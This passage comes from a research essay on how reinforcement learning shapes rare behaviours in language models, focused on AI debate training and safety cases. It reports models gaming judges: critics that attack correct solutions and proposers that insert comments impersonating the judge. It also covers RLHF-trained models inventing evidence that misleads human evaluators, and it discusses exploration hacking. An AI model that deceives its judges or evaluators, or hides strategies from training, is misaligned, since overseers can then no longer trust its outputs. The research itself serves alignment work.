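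(1−τ)ᴺ − (μ−τ)ᴺ − (1−μ)ᴺ.

Here τ is the probability of the rare kind of good answer and μ is the probability of any good answer. The first term covers all groups that miss the rare kind, and the other two remove the groups in which every answer wins or every answer loses.

Suppose truth-seekers give 2% of the speeches and win 60% of the time, while persuaders win half the time. Then τ is 0.012 and μ is 0.502. With groups of eight, about 90% of groups train the model but contain no winning speech by a truth-seeker. The figure is only 49% for pairs, because about half of all pairs tie and so don't train the model, and 21% for groups of 128, because most groups that large include a truth-seeker who wins. The middle sizes that developers tend to choose because of cost can therefore be the worst for a rare character.

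Good answers that a group does not sample can also lose probability. In the simplified model that Plyusov and colleagues analyse, the update lowers the logit of every unsampled answer when the group's rewards are positive on balance. The total probability of good answers can rise while the probability of the unsampled good ones falls.

Even when a truth-seeker appears, one debate is a noisy measure of its merits. It loses 40% of the time, and the update after a loss makes it less likely to appear again. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a useful gene can die out by chance in a small population. The random fluctuations are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers in the group, so halving them takes four times as many answers.

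The analysis so far covers one prompt, but Barzdukas and colleagues trained on 32 at a time, with eight answers each. A character that gives 2% of answers would appear at least once in 99.4% of such batches. That helps only if a win on one question strengthens the same character on others, and we can't tell from the equations whether it does.

### Where the models break down

The characters in these equations are separate and fixed, but a real speech might concede a point like a careful scientist and then close like a salesman, and the reward for a win strengthens both habits. If both characters are equally likely to write a speech, rewarding it doesn't favor either one. Barzdukas and colleagues did get small models to behave much like a mixture of fixed characters, but only by first training each character to identify itself, for example by name. Training can also change the characters themselves.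 A persuader that wins more often by quoting real trials may gradually become hard to tell from a truth-seeker, at least on questions where the trials support its side.

A network produces every text with the same weights, rather than having a separate logit for each character, so rewarding one text changes the probabilities of others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) estimate this effect in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* by comparing gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to make a given text more likely. Rewarding one text makes another more likely if their gradients point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposite directions.

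Huang and colleagues examined correct solutions to maths problems and found that solutions using the same method were much more likely to reinforce each other than solutions using different methods, which were nearly independent or in conflict. If characters behave like methods, rewarding a truth-seeker's speech about vitamins could also strengthen truth-seekers in speeches about tariffs. A rare character could then become more common much faster than the calculation for a single prompt implies. However, speeches on different subjects are much less alike than solutions to the same maths problem. Two speeches may share little except fluent English and a confident opening, and reinforcing those features would strengthen persuaders as well.

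A network may not be able to reach the best policy either. The filtered model keeps the old proportions of winning texts exactly and gives losing texts no probability, and Dymetman argues that a real network can only approximate this. With a small β, training then favors whichever approximation wins more often, even if it badly distorts the proportions. In a toy case with five texts, training favors a policy that wins 98% of the time over one that wins 93% of the time and almost matches the filtered proportions. The favored policy puts 88% of its probability on one text, which the filtered model would give 36%. A trained debater could therefore end up writing nearly everything as one character, even under a consistent judge, and the 29% is only what a perfectly flexible model would reach.

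In a debate, the opponent is usually learning too. If a model debates copies of itself, every win for one copy is a loss for another, so win rates must average one half. The figures of 0.5 and 0.6 average 0.525 at the starting weights, so they fit a fixed opponent rather than self-play. This difference matters less with only two characters. If truth-seekers beat persuaders 60% of the time and each character wins half its debates against its own kind, self-play also gives a reward gap of 0.1, whatever the mixture.

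A third character can make the gap shift or change sign. For example, a quibbler might beat truth-seekers by attacking every doubt they admit, but lose to persuaders, who admit none. Quibblers do better as truth-seekers displace persuaders, but their spread then helps persuaders recover, so the weights can cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. Hennes and colleagues show that in a biased version of that game, the replicator equation reaches the equilibrium on average over time, while policy gradient does not.

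A character that does badly early on may also recover slowly when conditions improve. Hennes and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, a game in which one player tries to match the other's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, policy gradient has made tails so unlikely that it adapts slowly. Adding a third option that always loses makes this much worse. Policy gradient's total shortfall compared with always playing tails then grows in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of an algorithm closely related to the replicator equation stays constant. A truth-seeker that loses to early opponents could likewise become too unlikely to recover quickly, even if it would beat the later ones. Hennes and colleagues propose a one-line change to policy gradient that removes the extra factor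 of the weight. It adapted faster in small poker games, but they did not try it on language models.

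## Does training strengthen the commonest behaviour or the best rewarded?

In most of the experiments that come closest to testing this, training strengthened the behaviour that earned the most reward, even when the model had started out preferring another. But training sometimes settled on a behaviour that earned less, and a good behaviour that was very rare at the start often became rarer. The experiments used maths problems, puzzles and games in which a program checked the answers, so they tested ways of solving a problem rather than characters arguing before a judge.

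### Three ways to write a solution

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained their models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training text. The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters and learned from general mathematical text mixed with collections of solved problems, each collection in its own format. TinyGSM contains 12.3 million solutions, each written as a Python function with the same name. OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million, with short programs between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million in ordinary English. The researchers could therefore tell from a solution's format which collection the model was imitating.

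They then trained the models on school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the format. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, each model soon wrote nearly all its answers in a single format. A small model trained on all three collections switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during the first pass through the problems, when its accuracy also rose fastest.

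Reward training sometimes strengthened a format that was less common at the start. One small model had trained on TinyGSM once and on OpenMathInstruct1 four times. Before reward training, it wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. Within the first pass of reward training, the TinyGSM format became the most common. That format is usually the more accurate of the two in models of this size.

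The researchers also trained a model on eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four. It started with about the same proportions of each kind of solution, and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but this time OpenMathInstruct1 solutions became dominant. The eight-copy model finished less accurate than the four-copy model, and its accuracy fell near the end of training. The same reversal happened with GRPO, where the eight-copy model's accuracy collapsed and did not recover.

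The result would have been hard to predict by sampling the starting policy, because neither the starting shares nor the accuracies indicated that the two models would end up with different formats. The extra copies may have made the OpenMathInstruct1 format quicker to improve once training began, but this is a guess.

The formula for the best policy also can't explain how complete the takeovers were. A program that checks answers is a consistent judge, so with a weak KL penalty the best policy keeps correct solutions in roughly their old proportions. If TinyGSM started at 28% of solutions and the other format at 62%, TinyGSM solutions would have to be correct about 42 times as often as the others to reach, say, 95%. Such a large difference is implausible when both formats use short Python programs. Rewarding one TinyGSM solution probably made all TinyGSM solutions more likely, because the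 network produces them with the same weights.

Another method, expert iteration, came closer to the formula. The researchers sampled 64 solutions to each problem, kept the correct ones, and trained the original model to imitate them. They then repeated this with samples from the improved model, but trained the original model again each time. The mix of formats shifted only mildly, but the resulting models were less accurate than with PPO. A model trained on eight copies of TinyGSM reached 60% accuracy with PPO but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration.

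A stronger KL penalty also preserved some variety. In the small model trained on all three collections, TinyGSM-style solutions still dominated with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, but some English solutions remained. With 0.001, the English solutions disappeared. Accuracy on a single attempt was about the same with either penalty. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts held steady under the stronger penalty and fell slightly under the weaker one. In other mixtures, removing the penalty gave much the same results as 0.001. Under GRPO, one kind of solution still replaced all the others, even with the stronger penalty.

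### Why the larger model chose differently

When Zhao and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the same three collections, its output converged on English. English was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM was its most accurate, so training strengthened neither the most common behaviour nor the best rewarded. On the mixture with four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the small model had converged on TinyGSM, but the larger one converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and ended up more accurate.

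Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at reaching right answers in English, while a small one has to rely on simple, predictable code. If so, the winning format was the one that could improve the most. The equations for characters leave out such improvement because they hold each character's average reward fixed. A truth-seeker that loses most of its early debates might win more than a persuader after practice, or the reverse, and early win rates wouldn't show it.

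A model's preference for one format can also reverse during training. In one GRPO run, the small model seemed to be settling on English, then abruptly switched to TinyGSM. Accuracy dropped at the switch and recovered afterwards. A developer who had stopped the run a little earlier would have concluded that the reward favoured English.

Reward training also standardised habits that didn't affect the reward. A small model trained only on TinyGSM used two styles of quotation mark around docstrings before reward training and settled on one during it, though either gives the same answer. In debate training, a character's mannerisms might spread in the same way, just because they appear in winning speeches.

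### Different strategies for different problems

In *Echo Chamber*, one format came to dominate across all problems. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that a model can instead learn to match its strategy to the problem. They invented an arithmetic on 11 scrambled symbols so that a model couldn't rely on the maths it already knew. In evaluation problems, the model gets a starting value and a list of operations and must find the result. In inversion problems, it gets the result and must find the starting value. It can solve either type by working forwards through the operations, which is easier for evaluation, or backwards from the end, which is easier for inversion.

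The researchers first trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to imitate worked solutions with two to five operations. One version learned only from forward solutions, another only from backward ones, and a third from a random mix of both. They then used reward training on problems with six to nine operations. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems.

| Worked solutions | Problem type | Before reward training (%) | After (%) |
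|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1 | 99.3 |
| Forward only | Inversion | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | Evaluation | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3 | 97.1 |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1 | 94.1 |

The models with one strategy never learned the other, even when they needed it. The model with both strategies learned within about 40 training steps to work forwards on evaluation and backwards on inversion. After that, it kept improving at carrying out each strategy, but more slowly. When the reward training used only short problems, like those in the worked solutions, the model with both strategies still learned to choose between them, but none of the models got better at carrying out a strategy.

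Krishnamurthy and colleagues also changed the mix of problems. When 90% of the problems were evaluation problems, about 90% of the solutions worked forwards. The model had learned to use each strategy where it worked, but the totals alone could be mistaken for evidence that training had favoured forward reasoning in general.

A debater could learn to do the same with characters. It might write as a truth-seeker on questions where the judge can check the evidence and as a persuader where the judge can't. That would resemble the switching between Alice and Bob that Marks and colleagues describe. The overall share of truth-seeking speeches would then depend largely on the mix of training questions. Researchers usually test debaters on questions with known answers, which tend to be easy to check, so the tests could miss the persuader.

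### Does reward training add abilities or only bring them out?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge. They also tested problems made by chaining smaller ones together. Reward training helped a model with longer chains if the worked solutions it had trained on included chains of two, but it did not help a model that had trained only on the separate parts.

Researchers disagree about how general this is, and *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) sets out both sides. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that a base model often catches up with its reward-trained version if both get enough attempts at each problem, which suggests that training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. But after Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models two operations separately, reward training taught the models to combine them.

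Qu argues that the answer depends on what the model can do when training starts. If it already produces complete solutions occasionally, reward training makes them more common. If it has every component skill but almost never combines them, reward training may or may not improve it. If it lacks one of the skills, it probably needs more examples first.

To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings: rotating the digits and adding three to the first digit. Three small models learned to do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any held-out combination of the two in 64 attempts per problem. After reward training, two of the three still solved none. The third, Gemma-3-1B, rose from 0 to 48%. It had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reward training, and those rare successes were apparently enough for the training to work. Qu then showed one of the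 failed models, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 worked combinations. Its success rate was then 6% before reward training and 45% after.

The best evidence that training can build something new comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained a model on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. For example, one rule might shorten "ae" to "c" and another "bc" to "a". Each step in the pretraining text applied one rule. In reward training, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens, and the harder problems were too long to finish one rule at a time.

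On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reward training, it could solve some of them within 16 attempts. It had begun to merge steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". Merged steps started to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and became more common than single steps at around 12,500, so most of the change would not have appeared in a shorter run.

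The researchers repeated the logical circuit simplification experiment using Qwen3-4B, a larger model with ordinary pretraining. After training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four levels of difficulty within 16 attempts, whereas the starting model had rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly used a shortcut that the training problems had never required.

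This is more than reweighting complete solutions, but merged steps became common only when the pretraining text contained runs of consecutive shortening steps. When Abdulsalam and colleagues broke up the runs but kept the overall share of shortening steps the same, merged steps did not develop as they had before, so the arrangement of the steps mattered more than their number. By analogy, a debater may learn little from many scattered admissions of doubt. It might learn more from whole exchanges in which someone concedes a point and still makes a good case, even if these are rarer.

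These results can be reconciled with those of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. In the rewriting task, 60% of the training problems were short enough to solve one rule at a time. The model therefore earned some rewards from the start and could improve from there, whereas a model that never succeeds gets no rewards to learn from.

Most debate training probably begins with some successes, since a language model can already write complete speeches as either character and one side usually wins. But the model may know how to concede a good objection and how to hold off a hostile opponent, yet rarely do both in one winning speech. Reward training might then fail to combine these skills into a successful truth-seeking debater.

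Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning (GRPO) with imitation of successful attempts. The reward depended only on the layout and the final letter, so an attempt could contain an invalid step and still succeed. Imitation copied such steps along with the rest of the attempt. GRPO suppressed them because it compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem, and invalid steps were more common in the failed ones.

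### When the better behaviour is too rare

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a good behaviour can be before training fails to pick it up. Their models played a text game in which a key opens a normal chest 80% of the time, but a few chests have a changed lock that only a hammer can open. If one lock in 20 has changed, two failures with the key raise the chance of a changed lock to 57%. The hammer would then succeed 57% of the time and the key about 35%, so switching to the hammer is the better choice.

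The researchers trained small models on 9 million games by a player who switched to the hammer as often as the evidence warranted. The models copied this closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reward training, with no KL penalty, lowered the first figure to 10% and raised the second to 77%. Both changes improved the models' choices, even though the key wins most games and the reward might have made the models keep trying it for longer.

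The result changed when the researchers made timely switching rare in the training games. When one in 23 decisions after two failures was a switch, 21 of 30 reward-training runs learned to switch. When at most one in 232 was, none of 90 runs learned to, and the hammer's small initial probability fell by between a quarter and a half in those runs.

In the equations for two characters, the one with the higher reward becomes more common from the first step, however slowly. Here the better-rewarded behaviour became less common, probably because the model doesn't learn each situation separately. The key works so often on the first try that rewarding its use makes the model more likely to use it even after two failures. Similarly, if persuaders win most of the easy debates, the reward for those wins could make truth-seekers less common on the hard questions where they would do better.

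Runs also usually learned to switch for all nine rules (pairings such as key and chest) or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none and 53 for all nine. In one run, the model never tried the alternative on one of the rules during training, yet the alternative's probability on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Success on some questions can therefore make a rare character more likely on questions where it has never appeared.

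Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt used the hammer and won. The chance of learning to switch was one in ten with about 10 such groups, even with about 35, and nine in ten with about 80. A second win in the same group added little, so for the same number of attempts, groups of 4 or 16 did much better than groups of 256.

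The same count gives a rough figure for debate. If truth-seekers start out writing 2% of speeches and win 60% of the time, about 9% of groups of eight contain a winning truth-seeker, so 35 successful groups would take about 380 groups. If they start at 0.1%, it would take about 7,300. The real threshold would probably be higher, because the truth-seeker's advantage over the persuader in that example is only 10 percentage points, compared with about 22 for the hammer over the key.

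### Does the starting mix wash out?

The researchers behind the 2026 debate training run mentioned earlier divide a developer's choices into two kinds: the prompts and initial weights, which set where training starts, and the order of turns and the judge's criteria, which set the direction it then moves. They concentrate on the second kind because they think the effect of the starting point may "wash out" as training gets longer. They also say that the starting point affects which equilibrium training ends in, and that it may matter most in small experiments.

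The hammer experiment partly supports them. When the researchers increased the training budget to four or eight times the original, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that appeared in one decision in 232, almost exactly as many as they had predicted from their count. For a switch ten times rarer, they estimate that it would take about 40 times the original budget for half the runs to succeed. More training can therefore overcome a low starting weight, but the amount needed rises roughly in proportion to the rarity, as it does for a rare character under the policy-gradient equation.

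*Echo Chamber* suggests the opposite. The starting mix of formats disappeared quickly, but which format survived depended on the training text, and the model that settled on the worse format got worse with more training instead of switching back. This is better described as lock-in, because a better format can earn little reward once it has almost disappeared from the samples.

Differences in overall ability don't seem to disappear quickly either. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Models with better pretraining were still ahead after the same amount of reward training, and those with longer pretraining also improved faster. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. However, most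 of the chess runs stopped well before performance levelled off, so the gap might close in much longer runs.

The chess models also show that a strong reward signal can strengthen bad behaviour as well as good. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also strengthened some wrong moves, even though the reward was always accurate.

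Marks and colleagues expect that as developers do much more post-training, it will become less accurate to say that post-training only brings out what is already in a network, because more training gives the network more opportunity to learn something new. Yet post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they noticed no decline that year in how well their theory predicted assistants' behaviour. They are unsure what will happen next.

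They also argue that training tends to reuse characters from pretraining when those characters suit the task. Characters might matter less if developers trained an AI system to run hundreds of factories from raw sensor readings, since no human in the training text does anything similar. But the training text is full of people who argue well, so by this reasoning debate training could keep drawing on them even at a much larger scale.

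### From solution formats to characters

In nearly all of these experiments, a right answer always earned more reward than a wrong one, so the best-rewarded behaviour was also the most accurate. A debate judge may reward persuasive characters more than truth-seeking ones, in which case more training will make the answers less accurate.

A solution format is also much simpler than a character. A program can recognise a TinyGSM solution by its function name, whereas one speech can mix the habits of both characters. And these models solved problems without an opponent.

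The way the updates work probably does carry over, because GRPO turns rewards into changes in probability in the same way whether the rewards come from an answer key or a judge. Rare behaviours should therefore still be hard to learn, and rewarding one text should still affect similar texts. A judge's mistakes add to these problems.

### Why a safety case for debate needs exploration guarantees

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. Most of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They want to show that debate training has made the system honest enough that its remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

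The argument's first claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which both debaters play their best strategies most of the time. Its second is that the system is mostly honest in any such equilibrium. If training stops somewhere else, the second claim doesn't apply, however good the rules of the debate are. Training might look as settled with two persuaders who have never met a skilled truth-seeker as it would with two honest experts.

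Buhl and colleagues expect that, with enough training, good play will generally be rewarded and the debaters will approach the equilibrium. They worry mainly about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep humans from learning about it. The safety case therefore requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters aren't missing out on high rewards from strategies they haven't tried.

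The hammer experiment suggests that such a guarantee is needed even when no model is hiding anything. The small models weren't deliberately avoiding the hammer. They used it too rarely, and ordinary training made them use it even less. A debater could fail to find a truth-seeker's best arguments for the same reason, and its reward would level off much as if it had reached the equilibrium.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to provide a robust guarantee. One of their ideas is to stop training one debater, Alice, and keep training her opponent, Bob, against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she hadn't been holding back a better strategy. But Bob's extra training has the same weakness as the original training. If the reply that would defeat Alice almost never appears in Bob's samples, he won't learn it, and Alice will pass the test.

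Another idea is to take many samples from a trusted model and use the best of them to estimate how much reward further exploration could bring. This doesn't depend on a rare strategy surviving training, but it does require enough samples to find that strategy. If a character has a weight of 0.1% in the trusted model, it would take about 3,000 samples on a question to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

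## Do judges reward persuaders more than honest experts?

Judges have rewarded both, depending on how researchers set up the contest. When a single AI system argues to a judge, rewarding it for persuasion tends to leave the judge no more accurate, and often less. When two debaters defend opposite answers and can quote evidence, the one with the right answer wins more often, and its lead grows as the debaters become more persuasive. But a critic rewarded only when the judge rejects an answer can learn to attack correct answers too, and weak judges accept those attacks. These experiments compare right answers with wrong ones, or fair criticism with false criticism. None measures the difference in reward between two identified characters, so we can only infer it.

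### A critic that attacked everything

The false attacks appeared in the 2026 debate training run whose researchers expected the effect of the starting point to "wash out". They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model, on the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset. The model wrote a solution as the proposer and reviewed it as the critic, and a judge model decided whether the solution was valid.

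The researchers compared four set-ups:

- **Answer key.** The proposer's reward depended on whether its answer was correct. They expected this to give the best result.
- **Consultancy.** The proposer argued to the judge alone. They expected this to give the worst.
- **Short debate.** The critic replied once to the solution.
- **Long debate.** The proposer then answered the critique, and the critic made a closing speech.

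They used a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, and then a stronger one, the same Qwen model that the debaters started from.

The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every set-up. With the weak judge, final accuracy under both kinds of debate fell between the results for consultancy and the answer key, as the researchers had expected. With the Qwen judge, the set-ups gave similar results, because that judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start and a critic had little to add.

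The critic was much worse. In the long debates, the Llama judge began to reject more and more correct solutions after about 50 training steps. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by calling a correct one incomplete and insufficient as a proof. It also learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct, then call it wrong in the closing speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but the increase was slower and smaller.

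The researchers mainly blame the rules of the game. The critic gains only by getting the solution rejected, nothing rewards it for honesty, and it always speaks last. Some simple algebra supports the point about incentives. Suppose a truth-seeking critic attacks wrong solutions and confirms correct ones, while a persuader attacks them all. They do equally well on wrong solutions. On correct ones, let f be the chance that the judge rejects the solution after a false attack, and h the chance that it does so after the critic has confirmed it. If a fraction c of the solutions is correct, the truth-seeker's average reward minus the persuader's is

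−c(f − h).

With c = 0.9, f = 0.2 and h = 0, the truth-seeker earns 0.18 less per debate. It earns less whenever a false attack works better than a confirmation, so a stronger judge shrinks the gap without reversing it. A small gap still moves weight towards the persuader, but more slowly, which fits what happened with the Qwen judge. The gap widens as the proposer improves, because the critic is given more correct solutions.

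The proposer could keep improving because its reward depends on a different comparison. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, but after hearing harsher critics accepts only 15% and 5%. A correct solution still earns 0.10 more than a wrong one on average, down from 0.50. The training compared each solution with the average of its group, so it would still push the proposer towards correct solutions, at about a fifth of the speed. The same debate can therefore reward the proposer for accuracy and the critic for bluster. The researchers note that someone who cares only about the solutions might accept this.

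The researchers present the results as an illustration. The plots come from one random seed, and they put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompt. They did little to improve the Llama judge's prompt, and they have not yet compared the trained critic with one that stays fixed. The problems have clear answers, unlike the research tasks they hope to use debate for. As possible fixes, they suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that its attack is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

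### Is the harsh critic a character?

The reward might have strengthened a character the model already knew. Exam markers, journal referees and online commenters dismiss work in much the same phrases, and a request for a critique might prompt the model to write like them. But the researchers' explanation doesn't depend on characters. A model could also learn, without taking on anyone's outlook, that emphatic rejection sways this judge.

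If training selected a character, the critic should show that character's other habits outside debate, as models trained on bad advice do. For instance, it might become dismissive when a user asks for comments on a poem. If the critic only learned a trick, its behavior should change only in debates. Nobody appears to have tested this. The researchers don't report how often the critic attacked correct solutions before training, so the character's prior weight is unknown.

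### Limiting the critic

A similar experiment at Google DeepMind had a better outcome. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems. The trained model solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more. One network played both proposer and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining fraction.

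Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It declared problems flawed, used authoritative language and inserted comments impersonating the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the reliability of the judge's verdicts stayed roughly constant for much longer. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with an answer key, and did not decline afterwards. But this required a limit of 50 to 150 words on each critique. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers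 restrict them.

They also criticise the earlier run, arguing that its starting model already did so well on MATH that the researchers had to hold it back by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens. That could explain part of the difference between the results, but so could the word limits, the stronger judge and the harder problems.

Even with the limits, an honest critic did not stay honest. One prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" who put the truth first and confirmed correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely did by the end, and critics given a more combative prompt had learned the same behaviour. The formula for the critic's reward gap predicts this result, and in this case the effect of the starting prompt did disappear. However, the final critic often pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, and when it quibbled over the wording of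 a problem instead, it rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

The reward could also override a prompt to give wrong answers. When Kenton and colleagues gave the proposer such a prompt, training brought it back to nearly the same peak accuracy as before, because solving the problem correctly was the easier way to win. But training did not correct a critic told to mislead a weakened judge. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, which the judge believed.

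Two further experiments suggest why honest critics struggle. In one, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the verdict that matched the answer key, whether that meant attacking a solution or defending it. The critic improved only slowly, although a separate test showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy, or that it changed its verdict too rarely.

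In the other, they trained on a fifth of the problems. Skill at mathematics then carried over to new problems much less well, but the drop was smaller for skill at convincing the judge. This may be because the same trick works on a judge whatever the problem, whereas a method for geometry may be no use in probability. Persuasive habits could therefore spread across questions faster than an expert's habits.

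### When persuasive debaters helped the judge

The earlier evidence was more encouraging, but it came from a different kind of debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. Two debaters could read the story, and each had to defend one of two answers. The judge could not read the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations really came from it. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote simultaneously, with a limit of 150 words.

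A language-model judge chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60%. The debate and consultancy scores give the reward gap between arguing for the right answer and arguing for the wrong one. With the model judge, the side with the right answer won 76% of debates and the other side won 24%, a gap of 52 percentage points. In consultancy, 54% accuracy means that the model judge believed a consultant with the right answer only 8 points more often than one with the wrong answer. For human judges, the gaps were 76 points in debate and 56 in consultancy.

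Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive without training them. Each speaker drafted several arguments, and another model chose the one most likely to convince the judge. In debates, this helped the side with the right answer more, so the judge became more accurate. Accuracy fell in consultancy, where the speaker has no opponent, because the selection helped speakers arguing for the wrong answer more.

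*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that the result for debate still holds when a model is actually trained. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on pairs of its own speeches to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the side it argued for. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, which widens the gap between right and wrong sides by 8 points. After consultancy training, the model persuaded the judge more often, but the judge was no more accurate.

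Trained debaters also quoted 96% more words from the story than they had before training. Trained consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated the first. Debaters' win rates under the original judge and a second judge, GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for consultants was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

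Surprisingly, refutation contributed little. The judge did almost as well (75%, against 77% in debates) when it read speeches from two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. The opponent apparently helped mainly by supplying evidence for the other answer. Training against an opponent may also have made unsupported assertions a poor tactic, because the judge would read them next to a speech with quotations.

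In both experiments the debaters had to defend an assigned answer, so the reward gap is between debaters defending right and wrong answers, not between truth-seekers and persuaders. If right answers win more often, a persuader who knows the answer and may choose a side will usually argue for the truth too. An ideal persuader could never earn less than a truth-seeker, since it could say the same thing as the truth-seeker whenever that wins. Truth-seekers can earn more only against persuaders who misread the judge, for instance by bluffing when bluffs fail. A good judge helps mainly by leaving fewer questions on which the two would say different things.

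Real models are far from ideal persuaders, and some may argue better for what they believe, as the belief study found. Honesty could therefore have an advantage in practice that it wouldn't have with ideal persuaders.

### What happens without an opponent

Ordinary training on human feedback resembles consultancy, except that the model chooses its own answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models this way on QuALITY questions and programming problems, without telling them to deceive. People then had three minutes to check an answer against its passage, or ten minutes to check a program.

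Training the model made people approve its answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but hardly made the answers more correct. In one version of the reading task, people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than random guessing. They accepted 65% of the wrong answers, up from 41%. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. In the programming task, it learned to write less readable code that passed the few simple tests people tended to try.

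Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators little time, and the models were small even for 2024. With an hour for each passage, people might have caught many of the errors, but supervisors usually have limited time too. The models also did not need to be cleverer than the evaluators to get errors past them.

Political persuasion follows a similar pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would change a listener's opinion. At every turn of a conversation, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the listener's opinion most. This method increased the shift in agreement produced by a small Llama model from about 6 to about 9 points on a 100-point scale. That made it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. The method also added about one checkable claim per conversation in the open models they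 tested. Across the study, methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Both the trained debaters and these chatbots learned to offer more evidence, but the debaters' judge became more accurate while the chatbots' listeners heard more false claims. The debaters' quotations came from a fixed text, and an opponent who had read the same text argued the other side. The chatbots' listeners had neither protection. A judge that rewards evidence it can't check is therefore likely to get more false claims along with the additional evidence.

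### Letting strategies compete

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards for persuasion and for truth more directly. Its method, DebateQD, evolves the prompts that tell debaters how to argue, without changing the model's weights. It starts with 35 prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. The prompts compete in debates about QuALITY stories over 20 generations. In each generation, DebateQD removes the weaker half of every family, and a language model writes variations on the rest.

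Reedi and colleagues tested two ways of rating prompts on Qwen models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, with between 3 and 100 training questions. The first rates a prompt by how often it persuades the judge. In the second, prompts work in pairs, and each pair is rated by how often the judge picks the right answer.

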